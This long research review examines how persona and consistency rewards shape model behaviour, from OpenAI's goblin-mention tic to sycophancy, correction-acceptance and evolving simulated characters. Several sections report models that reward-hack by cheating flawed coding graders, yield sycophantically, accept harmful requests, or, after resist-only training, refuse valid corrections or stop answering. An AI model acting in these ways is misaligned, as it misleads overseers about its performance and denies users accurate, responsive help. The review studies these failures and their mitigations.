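OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells Codex not to talk about the six tic creatures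 or other animals unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction.

The instruction treats the symptom and is itself rather rigid, since it also rules out good metaphors about elephants. Filtering by word has a similar weakness because it removes only the tics that somebody has noticed, and the reward can still produce others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that automatically looks for new habits as they appear during training and penalizes them. In experiments on clinical counselling, some habits became much rarer after the penalty, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until training ended.

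Goblin metaphors are a small problem in themselves, and OpenAI concedes that a single one could be charming. But the Nerdy reward encouraged adherence to the persona, so a judge asked whether a goblin metaphor suited a playful, nerdy mentor could reasonably have said yes every time.

### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

OpenAI's account doesn't explain why a habit would spread beyond the prompt under which it was rewarded. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody gives it a role, and that this persona also influences every other role. If the training prompt brings out something close to the default, training changes the part that all the roles share and the habit spreads to them, whereas a habit trained with a very different character stays with that character.

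To test this, they fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising a user's wrong answer, and cheating on coding tests. They trained each behaviour separately under 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and personas such as a secretary, an amnesiac and a homunculus. To make the goblin data, they told a model to answer ordinary questions in the nerdy voice and always include a goblin. When asked for the time in Perth, it cited "the ancient wisdom of the goblins" that the hour is never quite what it seems.

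They measured how narrowly a habit stayed with its prompt as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and then did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of 16.6 points. The habit spread further in Llama, where the rates were 60.1% under that prompt and 50.5% under others.

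They also measured how far each prompt's persona was from the default before any fine-tuning. They fed the model 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged its internal activations, and compared the result with the average under no system prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the habit tended to be. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama, and the researchers recommend using it only to rank prompts.

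The theory seems to predict that the goblin habit in OpenAI's models should not have spread. When Zhao and colleagues trained the habit under the Nerdy sentence, narrowness was 61.9 points, so it hardly spread. The result changed when they first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt and then trained it again under another prompt. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins, averaged over three such prompts.

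| Goblin training | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second-stage prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then second-stage prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the jump from 0.4% to 68.0% comes from the first stage, which by itself put goblins in 46.4% of the other replies. But the second stage added another 22 points under prompts it never used, whereas it had added almost nothing to a model that hadn't gone through the first stage. This resembles OpenAI's loop, in which goblins entered the general fine-tuning data and later training built on them. It also suggests that a developer can't judge from tests on a fresh model whether a persona reward is safely contained.

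Zhao and colleagues tried directly moving the Nerdy persona closer to the default by training the model to give its default replies under the Nerdy sentence. Cheating learned in later training spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 points to about zero. Narrowness for the goblins fell much less, from 61.9 to 51.3. A verbal tic may be easier to contain than a general way of approaching tasks, but one experiment on small models is weak evidence.

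Unlike in the OpenAI case, the goblins in these experiments came from supervised fine-tuning on examples that all contained one, not from a reward that happened to favour them. Each context was also a fixed system prompt, while in a real chat the context builds up over many turns as well. In the paper's one reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat a flawed grader on coding tasks under an expert-programmer prompt, and it cheated in 53.6% of its answers even under a prompt that told it not to. So behaviour learned from a reward can spread too, and an instruction may not stop it. In a separate test, the researchers trained the same model to accept harmful requests. A system prompt ordering it to refuse cut acceptance from 100% to 26.2%, but the original model had accepted none. OpenAI's instruction to Codex may likewise reduce mentions of goblins without eliminating them.

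The paper also offers a way to keep a habit from spreading beyond the prompt it was trained under. During training, it adds a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour with no system prompt moves away from that of the original model. This cut the rate at which Qwen mentioned goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt from 39.4% to 4.5%, but left the rate under the training prompt slightly higher, at 61.0%. The penalty would have helped OpenAI's other users, but Nerdy users would still have got goblins, even in answers to unrelated questions. In the coding experiment, the penalty almost eliminated cheating under every prompt, including the training prompt, where it fell from 49.8% to 0.2%. The researchers suspect that this is because a reward can only reinforce a trick the model has already tried, and the penalty makes the model less likely to try it. The penalty may work the same way for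 a rewarded tic, but nobody has tried it.

### What a catchphrase rubric rewards

A judge that reads the whole conversation should notice a template, and the one in *DynSess* does. It reads ten turns at a time and scores four qualities from 1 to 5, starting at 3 and moving up or down for specific evidence. Three annotators had long conversations with five models, and Zhang and colleagues checked how often each automatic judge put a pair of models in the same order as the annotators did. On interactive ability, their judge agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, but only 20% of the time when it scored one turn at a time. That is far worse than chance, so the single-turn scores were usually higher for the model the annotators had ranked lower.

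Two of the judge's instructions are in tension, though. The judge deducts points for role consistency if a character's "signature catchphrases or linguistic habits appear sporadically and highly unstably", but it also deducts points for human-likeness if very similar sentence structures appear two or more times, for example if every reply opens with a light chuckle.

A ship's captain might have the phrase "steady as she goes" in his profile. If he uses it twice in ten replies, both times in bad weather, the judge may call it sporadic and mark him down. If he opens every reply with it, he loses points for repeating a structure. He can avoid both deductions by using the phrase in every reply, each time in a different place. Neither instruction covers whether the phrase suits the moment, which would determine how often a real captain said it.

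A charitable judge could read the catchphrase instruction as covering only a voice that comes and goes, which is a real form of drift. The top score for role consistency also requires a character to show different sides in different situations, which rewards some responsiveness. Nobody has tested what this one instruction does to a trained model. But the judge agreed with the annotators least on role consistency, at 67%, so one would not want to push a model very hard on that score.

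Training against the judge shows what happens when one does. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on conversations that the judge had helped to select. They then continued in two ways, either with a version of DPO that compares ten-turn stretches of conversation or with reinforcement learning that scores whole ten-turn sessions. These are the scores for human-likeness, the quality that covers repeated templates:

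| Training | Judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on judge-selected conversations | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| The same, then session-level DPO | 4.32 | 3.34 |
| The same, then session-level reinforcement learning | 4.50 | 3.25 |

Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain in the judge's human-likeness scores, 0.37, but human raters' scores fell by 0.06. That drop is too small to matter much by itself, and the human raters did find the same model better at driving the conversation forward. The researchers conclude that this kind of training is more prone to fit the evaluator's quirks. They didn't count repeated phrases, so it isn't clear whether templates were among those quirks.

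### Measuring repetition

The usual way to count repetition is with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Steady as she goes" is a 4-gram, and a text that contains it six times has a lot of n-gram repetition. Song and colleagues used a related measure when they counted distinct word pairs across replies.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) used an n-gram repetition score to compare ways of training Qwen3-4B to write short stories. The training resembles persona training in that an LLM judge scores the output against a written description of what is wanted, though the study did not involve personas. After reinforcement learning with one fixed rubric of story qualities, such as plot coherence and character depth, the repetition score rose from the untrained model's 11.51 to 13.58, or about 18%. Some of the trained model's stories also contained stray non-English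 words. Both figures are single scores without error bars, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The model's entropy also fell under the fixed rubric, to 73% of its starting value. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words, and a model with low entropy keeps making the same choices. Still, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, rated these stories above the untrained model's 57.5% of the time. A developer who looked only at quality scores would have seen an improvement and missed the repetition.

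Another experiment by Motwani and colleagues is closer to persona training, where adherence is often the only thing rewarded. They trained each model on a single criterion. The models kept improving on their own criterion throughout the 200 training steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. A score for adherence alone could also keep rising after the conversations had started to get worse.

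To fix this, they introduced 13 criteria one at a time, with the newest carrying half the weight, and had the judge compare stories in pairs instead of giving absolute scores. Repetition dropped to 7.52, well below the untrained model's level, and entropy stayed at 93% of its starting value. Rubric-based training therefore doesn't have to make a model repetitive, but the criteria have to cover more than one quality. The same applies to rewards that combine several persona traits.

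General preference training can fail far more severely. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on a small model with an ordinary reward model for response quality. The reward kept rising while the replies more than doubled in length. After one pass through the data, another model rated them better than the starting model's replies less than 1% of the time. Fu and colleagues got much better results by rescaling the reward to between 0 and 1. A persona judge that answers yes or no already has that range, so its scores can't keep rising, but the witty tutor can still earn the maximum by joking every time.

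N-gram scores would also have missed the goblins, because one goblin doesn't make a reply or the conversation around it repetitive. The habit shows up only when someone counts the right word across thousands of conversations. OpenAI counted "goblin" and "gremlin" in November because a safety researcher had run into a few of them and asked colleagues to add the words to the check.

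## Holding a position against valid corrections

Suppose an AI tutor tells a student that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, and the student replies, "Are you sure?" The student has given no reason, so the tutor might check its answer but should then keep it. If the tutor had wrongly said "higher" and the student quoted a textbook that said "lower", the tutor should correct itself. And if the student asks the tutor to stop joking, it should stop.

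A consistency reward can favour holding firm in all of these cases. A strict line-to-line reward gives a tutor 1 for repeating its mistake and 0 for correcting it. A prompt-to-line reward will rarely affect an answer about boiling points, because few profiles mention them, but it could if the profile described a confident expert who stands by her explanations. If the profile calls the tutor witty, the same reward can penalize it for dropping the jokes.

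### When to accept a correction

A model often can't be certain whether a correction is valid. Let p be the probability that it is, given everything the model has to go on. Let Lw be the loss from accepting a wrong correction and Lm the loss from refusing a right one. Accepting then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × Lw, and refusing has an expected loss of p × Lm. Accepting is better when

(1 − p) × Lw < p × Lm

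which rearranges to

p > Lw / (Lw + Lm)

If accepting a false correction is as bad as refusing a true one, the model should accept any correction that is more likely right than wrong. When a caller tells a banking assistant that the account number on file is out of date, accepting a false claim could send money to a thief, while refusing a true one inconveniences the customer. If the first error is 19 times as bad as the second, the assistant should accept the claim only when it is more than 95% likely to be true. For a cooking assistant told about a nut allergy, refusing a true claim is the worse error, since wrongly believing the user only makes the recipe a little duller. If refusing a true claim is 99 times as bad, the assistant should accept any claim that is more than 1% likely to be true.

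For a request, p is the probability that the user is entitled to what she asks for. Repeating the request doesn't raise p, so a tutor that should decline "just write my essay" the first time should also decline it the fifth time.

A reward for adherence alone contains no loss for refusing a right correction, so Lm is 0 and the threshold is Lw/Lw, or 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the model never changes its position. The reward is a little harsher in practice, because it penalizes the model for accepting even a right correction. A reward for pleasing the user instead sets Lw to 0, which puts the threshold at 0, so the model accepts any correction that has any chance of being right.

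Never changing its position can be a good policy for a model that cannot tell valid challenges from invalid ones. Suppose 30% of the challenges it receives are valid, and refusing a valid correction is as bad as accepting an invalid one. A model that never changes fails on 30% of challenges, and one that always changes fails on 70%. Never changing would remain the better policy unless the first error were more than 2.3 times as bad as the second. To do better, the model has to tell valid challenges from invalid ones. For example, a model that accepted 80% of the valid challenges and 10% of the invalid ones would fail on only 13%.

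The model that never changes its position also gets a perfect score on any test that contains only invalid challenges, and researchers have often measured sycophancy with such tests. For example, the sycophancy test in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) counts how often a model picks the answer the user suggested, so the best strategy would have been to ignore the user altogether.

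### Training models to resist persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, ran an early experiment that trained models to resist persuasion and then checked whether they still accepted correct arguments. For training data, they had two small models debate trivia questions. The model replying at each turn wrote several alternatives, so each question produced a tree of conversations. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. The researchers then used pairs of replies to the same message, one scoring higher than the other, for supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

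They trained one version of each model only to resist wrong arguments, another only to accept right ones, and a third on an equal mix. They then tested the models on new trivia dialogues. In half of these, the model had a right answer and was given an argument for a wrong one. In the other half, it had a wrong answer and was given an argument for the right one. The last column of the table applies the results to a case where 30% of challenges are valid.

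| Model and training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction | Fails if 30% of challenges are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 23.1% |

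Resist-only training made the 8B model twice as good at keeping right answers but a third as good at accepting corrections. It reduces the model's failures when 30% of challenges are valid, but increases them when more than about 41% are. Balanced training did better than both the original model and resist-only training at any share of valid challenges. With 30% valid challenges, a program that always repeated its first answer would fail 30% of the time, and of the six models in the table, only the balanced 70B model would do better.

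The 70B result looks the most dramatic but is harder to interpret. Resist-only training cut the model's acceptance of valid corrections from 61.5% to 13.7% without making it better at resisting. Stengel-Eskin and his co-authors report that in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all, which would lower both figures. The 8B model and Mistral-7B show the stubbornness more clearly. Mistral-7B's acceptance rate fell from 65.6% to 22.4% while its resistance rose from 25.3% to 64.7%.

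Results from the same 70B model show how a test of resistance can hide the damage. After the challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell by 33 points and the resist-only model's fell by 0.4. But the resist-only model was right only 43.9% of the time before the challenge, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model. The balanced model's accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after.

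In the same study, the balanced 8B model's choice of whether to switch could be predicted about 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. In effect, the model was estimating p from its own knowledge, which is sensible for trivia it has partly learned. That would help less when a student says her exam has moved to Tuesday, because the model has no knowledge to check that against.

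A consistency reward resembles resist-only training in that both reward the model for holding firm and never for giving way. The consistency reward is worse in one respect. It rewards the model for standing by whatever it said first, right or wrong, while the resist-only data at least favoured replies that led to right answers. This gives reason to expect at least as much rigidity from a consistency reward, but only by analogy, because the resist-only experiments used trivia with no persona.

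### Anti-sycophancy training that overcorrects

Later work has repeated the comparison with other methods. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) did so with two DPO datasets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One rewarded refuting misleading appeals, and the other also rewarded agreeing with correct ones. The dialogues covered both safety and factual questions.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested for overcorrection. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added a hint in which the user gave the correct answer but said they weren't sure. The table shows how often each model took the hint.

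| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, rewarding right final answers | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

The models fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users rejected most of the right answers that users offered them. Models trained with SMART, the researchers' own method, accepted about as many right answers as untrained models that were only prompted to think step by step. SMART first searches through many possible chains of reasoning for each question. It then trains the model with a reward for the final answer and a smaller reward for each step that reduces uncertainty about the right answer.

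The training problems for SMART all had a user who wrongly doubted a right answer or supplied a false claim, so the data gave the model no practice at accepting corrections. It still accepted them, which suggests that rewarding good reasoning may preserve a model's ability to change its answer better than rewarding disagreement does. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained model with an ordinary prompt, so it isn't clear how many right answers the fine-tuned models would have accepted before training. The nearest substitute is the step-by-step prompt, but models with that prompt kept to the truth less than 15% of the time when the user was wrong, so they may have accepted the correct hints because they accepted nearly everything.

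*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* compares models before and after DPO training, using four small open models and four sets of questions. One set of training pairs taught a model to keep a right answer when a user objected without evidence, another taught it to correct a wrong answer when someone supplied evidence, and a third combined the two.

Training models only to resist pressure reduced unsupported yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model worse at updating on evidence. Some of the losses were small. The largest was on a fact-checking dataset, where Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure 32.9 points less often but corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when shown a relevant passage. With joint training on the same dataset, yielding still fell by 26.4 points, and the model updated slightly better than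 before training.

The trade-off didn't appear on questions about obscure people and things, where training the same Llama model against pressure cut its yielding by 41.9 points and improved its updating by about 10. Even with joint training, each of the four models had at least one dataset where the two abilities didn't improve together. Qwen3-8B did worst. It had yielded to pressure only 17% of the time before training, and training against pressure made it yield more on all four datasets.

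Even before any training to distrust users, the models also discounted evidence that came from the user. All four corrected fewer of their mistakes when the same reference note appeared as the user's own opinion. On average, Gemma-3-4B corrected 59.8% of its mistakes with the neutral wording and 44.7% with the user's.

These experiments tested whether models resist pressure and accept factual corrections, but not whether they follow legitimate requests to behave differently. This gap is significant for personas because such requests usually concern tone or length and come without evidence. A model that had learned to change only when shown evidence could wrongly demand it from a user who just wants shorter answers.

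### Why the two abilities are hard to separate

Models seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms when they give in to pressure and when they accept valid corrections. Shapira and colleagues searched two open models for the weights that mattered most when the model gave in to a user's unsupported claim, and set 1,000 of them to zero in each. The models have billions of weights, and their performance on general tasks barely changed. They became less sycophantic, as intended, but also less likely to accept claims from experts, reference works and tools, including correct ones.

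The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in the prompt. About a third of the weights it selected were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. The two behaviours therefore share only some of their weights, which leaves some room for training to separate them. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found a similar overlap by another method. On one dataset, the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding and the 50 that contributed most to updating had between 32 and 45 neurons in common, depending on the model.

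*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) offers evidence that part of the trade-off comes from short replies. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. The objection supplies no information, so a model can improve its answer only by rethinking the question.

Lee's rule for whether the challenge helps has a similar form to the acceptance threshold. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right at first, c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects after the challenge, and k the share of its right answers that it abandons. The challenge changes accuracy by

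(1 − a) × c − a × k

so it helps when a is less than c/(c + k). Qwen3-4B got about 66% of one set of questions right at first. When its replies could be no longer than 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. The break-even point was therefore 59%, and the challenge cost it 1.3 points of accuracy, a loss small enough to be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of its mistakes and abandoned 13.6% of its right answers. That raised the break-even point to 76%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

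The gain from longer replies came from this model correcting many more wrong answers. It also abandoned more right answers than before, so it hadn't become firmer. When Lee instead made the model answer immediately and adjusted its internal activations to stop it from giving in, the rate of abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero. But the rate of corrected mistakes also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same.

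This complicates the advice to hold firm against pressure that comes without reasons. "Are you sure?" is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, but it can be a good reason to check. The tutor that rechecks its claim about boiling points and finds a mistake should say so, but a strict line-to-line reward would penalize it for that. A profile that calls for one-line replies could also make a model worse at correcting itself by leaving it no room to think. Lee didn't test personas, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

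### Persona prompts and slow learning

Evidence that an answer or a plan is wrong can come from a user or build up from the results of the model's own actions. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as one of three characters, using only prompts and no training. The rich character had $10,000 and was told to preserve it, the middle-income character had $500 and was told to seek steady growth, and the poor character had $50 and was told to "take calculated risks". Each round, the model chose whether to bet or stop and rated the risk from 0 to 100.

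A win on any machine paid double the stake. One machine paid out half the time and another 35% of the time. The last started at 40%, and its odds rose after each loss. The model had to infer the odds from the results. The rich character nearly always stopped after one round, while the poor one played 37 rounds on average, and at least half of its sessions reached the 50-round limit.

The poor character's risk rating settled at about 65 within roughly five rounds and then hardly moved. The correlation between round number and rating was 0.032 (0 means no trend), compared with 0.320 for the middle-income character. Dubedy concludes that the persona sets the model's expectations at the start and that later results barely change them. On the 35% machine, a player loses an average of 30 cents per dollar staked, so a player who learned from the results should have become steadily more pessimistic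 and probably left.

The correlation is a weak measure of this, though. It combines all three machines, so if the model had come to see one machine as riskier and another as safer, the two trends could have cancelled out. On the fair machine, there was little to learn after the first few rounds. The characters may also differ partly because their sessions differed in length. The middle-income character's ratings also levelled off after about five rounds, but that character played fewer than eight on average, so the early rise made up much more of its data.

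The model's fairness ratings for the machines are more convincing evidence of slow learning. Averaged across characters, the model rated the fair machine 60.0 out of 100 and the 35% machine 54.3, a small gap for such different odds. But the study had no condition without a persona, so the slow learning may come from GPT-4.1 and not from the characters it played. Dubedy recommends giving such agents an explicit step for reflecting on their results, which the experiment didn't try.

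### When a test counts warmth as inconsistency

Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, tested a healthcare assistant, a customer support agent and a financial adviser over ten-turn conversations. This too was a study of prompted personas, and the researchers say that they didn't consider the effects of training. A second model played a hostile user who tried tactics such as false claims of authority and emotional manipulation. An automatic judge then scored the whole conversation, using this formula for consistency:

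consistency = 1 − contradiction rate − 0.1 × number of tone shifts

The score can't go below 0. An assistant that never contradicted itself but changed its tone three times would score 0.7.

When the hostile user used six tactics instead of one, the healthcare assistant's consistency score fell from 0.831 to 0.614, and the other two agents' scores fell by similar amounts. The researchers report that the main cause was unstable tone rather than contradiction. The agents often switched between formal and empathetic language when the user made emotional appeals, which the researchers counted as a departure from the persona.

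Some of the drift the test detected was real. Under emotional pressure, the healthcare assistant gave advice that closely resembled a diagnosis, which its instructions prohibited. But the formula would subtract the same 0.1 if the assistant had followed every rule and only spoken more gently to a frightened patient. The researchers' definition of failure is better than their formula here because it includes a tone that doesn't fit "the conversational context". Under that definition, an assistant that stayed brisk with a frightened patient would also fail, but the formula has no term for this.

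The effect on the final results was modest, because consistency makes up only a fifth of the overall score. Consistency accounts for about 0.04 of the healthcare assistant's 0.20 fall in that score, and breaches of the rules and loss of the role account for most of the rest. The judge's consistency scores correlated well with those of three human experts (0.75), but the experts used the same scoring rules as the judge, so their agreement can't show whether changes of tone should be penalized.

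When the formula is used as a test, it affects only how the agents rank. If a developer used it as a training reward, the healthcare assistant would learn to speak to a frightened patient in the same tone it uses for everyone else. The reward drops by 0.1 when the assistant adopts a gentler tone and by another 0.1 when it returns to its usual one, so an assistant that had already softened its tone would also get a higher reward by staying gentle after the patient had calmed down and wanted plain facts.

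## Characters and simulated people whose circumstances change

Simulated people have to change more deeply than an assistant that only adopts a gentler tone with a frightened patient. A simulated patient whose treatment works should feel better, a student should understand more by the end of a lesson, and a character in a long story may marry, lose a job or grow up. A simulated person who goes through such events unchanged may match the profile perfectly and still be unrealistic.

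### Patients who never improve and patients who always do

Researchers build simulated patients and students mostly to train or test their conversation partners, so the outcome has to depend on how well the partner does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of real patients would improve with a skilled counsellor and 10% with a poor one. A test measures that 40-point difference, and training depends on it.

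If a simulated patient never improves, two counsellors tested on it will both score 0%, and if the patient recovers whenever a counsellor says something kind, both will score 100%. In either case, the test can't show which counsellor is better. Rewarding a counsellor for the patient's improvement would then teach it nothing, and if the reward also included a small bonus for short replies, the counsellor would learn only to be brief.

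A simulated patient who is merely stubborn also makes testing harder. If training cut both rates, from 50% and 10% to 5% and 1%, the difference would shrink from 40 points to 4, and a tester would need about 17 times as many conversations to detect it with the same confidence.

The consistency reward of Abdulhai and colleagues helps prevent simulated patients from always improving, but optimizing for it too strongly would produce patients who never improve.

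*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which models prompted to play users were wordy, sounded like assistants or showed unrealistic patience. An overly patient simulated user gives the assistant being tested more chances to recover from a mistake than a real person would.

To fix this, they trained a separate simulator for each of five volunteers on about 800 of the roughly 1,000 messages each had written in role-play chats, and kept the rest for testing. The training data included the points at which the volunteer left. When an LLM judge was given a real and a simulated message and had to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 56% of the time, compared with 18% for an ordinary prompted model. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. But all the volunteers had chatted with the same character model, so the data can't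 show how they would have treated a much better or worse one.

### Scoring a change by its cause

Zhu and colleagues used these simulators to test 16 models that play characters. An LLM judge read each whole conversation and scored the character from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. For emotional development, a character scores lowest if its emotions reverse, escalate or disappear abruptly "without events that justify the change", and highest if the changes are "gradual, event-grounded, layered" and carried into later turns. The rubric also penalizes rigidity directly, by giving the lowest adaptability score to a character who continues on the wrong path after a correction.

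This fixes the main problem with a judge that sees only one line and the profile, because the judge can now see what caused a change. But the rule mixes up cause and speed. If a patient terrified of cancer gets a clear test result, her fear may lift within a minute. The event justifies the change, so the lowest score doesn't apply, but a strict judge would withhold the highest score because the change wasn't gradual.

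The rubric also includes an older idea of consistency, under which a character gets the top score for persona stability only if identity, personality, values and role stay "fully stable throughout the complete session". A character who changes her values for a good reason could therefore score 5 for emotional development but lose points for stability. This matters little in a short chat, where characters rarely have reason to change their values.

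The scores suggest that stability and development are separate abilities. Grok 4.3 came seventh of the 16 models on persona stability, with 4.38, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 4.29. But it came second to last on emotional development, with 2.72 against 3.85 for Opus, and last on plot progression, with 1.71. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether persona training caused the pattern.

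*AdaMARP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores "Motivation & Value Stability" in stories where the circumstances are meant to change. One model plays all the characters except the user's, and another decides who speaks next, when the scene changes and when a new character enters. Each character has a profile and a motive for the current scene. The judge receives these profiles and motives with the full 20-turn dialogue, so it can distinguish an unmotivated shift in values from one that the story explains, such as a sister turning against her brother after learning that he sold the family home.

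AdaMARP also provides some evidence from training, where practice with changing circumstances apparently made characters' values steadier. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on scenes from 81 books, and its score for motives and values rose only from 8.35 to 8.40 out of 10. When they added dialogues written by GPT-5-Chat, each with at least one change of scene and one new character, the score rose to 8.81.

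But the test stories came from the same collection of GPT-5-Chat dialogues, and GPT-5-Chat also judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect a shared style. The scores varied by about a point from one dialogue to the next.

All five commercial models played characters better on average with a short prompt than with a more restrictive one, by 0.02 to 0.30 points, when GPT-5-Chat was the judge. Xu and colleagues think that too many rules made the models less able to respond to new scenes and people. The differences are small, and two of the five reversed when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge.

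One of the paper's headline comparisons is probably wrong. It reports that a trained 8-billion-parameter model, averaging 8.89, outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaging 8.07. But in the paper's comparison of judges, 8.07 is Gemini's score with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and its score with GPT-5-Chat as judge is 9.01.

*PERSONA* (2026), a paper on controlling personality through a model's internal activations, includes a benchmark called PERSONA-EVOLVE. Its designers create characters with realistic jobs and social roles, write storylines in which the characters' emotions improve or worsen over several turns, and turn the steps into situations for the model to respond to. They also define the style of response they expect, given the character and the emotional demands of the moment. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the story gives the character cause to change, because it already has a description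 of how the character should have changed. A model that keeps the same mood throughout will not match that description.

This design's weakness is that the storyline exists before the conversation begins, so it can test whether a character responds to bad news, but not whether a simulated patient improves because her counsellor counselled her well.

### Letting the profile change

A judge that accepts justified change still needs an up-to-date description of the character. *PHASE-Tree* uses the example of Chandler Bing from *Friends*, who begins the series sarcastic and afraid of commitment and ends it as a husband who trusts his wife. A model that has him joke about commitment in a scene from his marriage captures his voice but portrays him as he was in an earlier season. *PHASE-Tree* calls this stale-state failure.

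In *EvolvingWorld*, Zong, Guo and colleagues (2026) give each character a profile and a separate hidden tracker for weak signs of change. Mood can change quickly, but personality changes only after enough evidence has built up in the tracker. They trained models to make these updates using 138,596 examples from 57 books told in chronological order.

Order matters because later scenes show which changes in a character lasted. In one example from Zong and colleagues, an idle student reflects on his life after a failure. If he is working steadily in a later scene, the reflection counts as a real change in the training data. When the model simulates a new story, it has no later scenes to draw on, so it has to learn which reflections tend to last. Zong and colleagues report that quality declined less over long stories than with earlier systems.

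*PHASE-Tree* uses fixed thresholds instead. Name and gender never change, and the backstory can only grow. Below these are three layers that can change: the persona, what the character has learned or promised in the current scene, and the emotion of the moment. After each episode, GPT-4.1 proposes changes to the persona, and a simple program rejects any that don't meet all of these conditions:

- enough different episodes contain evidence for the change
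- enough of the evidence consists of highly significant events, such as a wedding or a dismissal
- enough episodes have passed since the same field last changed

Personality and speaking style can change only after 16 episodes of evidence that include six highly significant events, and the gap is also 16 episodes. Habitual behaviour needs three episodes of evidence and a gap of three, with no minimum number of major events. Relationships, hobbies and occupation can change after one major event or two moderate ones, with a gap of two episodes.

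Some of these rules themselves cause rigidity. If a character gets engaged in one episode and is jilted in the next, the profile will still list them as engaged in the third, because the gap is too short. The system also handles absence inconsistently. Its instructions to GPT-4.1 forbid dropping a fact merely because recent scenes haven't mentioned it, but a later clean-up step demotes romantic partners who lack recent evidence. A girlfriend who spends half a season abroad could lose her place in the profile without a breakup.

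Nadia, the simulated patient who feels low and hopeless until a treatment starts to work, shows how the different rules treat a recovery.

| Rule | Gradual recovery through treatment | Overnight recovery for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency reward of Abdulhai and colleagues, with a strict judge | Hopeful lines score 0 | Hopeful lines score 0 |
| Emotional development, Zhu and colleagues | Up to 5 | 1 |
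| Motives and values, Xu and colleagues | The dialogue explains any new motives | The dialogue doesn't explain them |
| Hidden tracker, Zong and colleagues | Evidence builds up until the profile changes | The evidence waits in the tracker |
| Thresholds, *PHASE-Tree* | Mood changes at once, personality after 16 episodes | Mood changes at once, personality stays the same |

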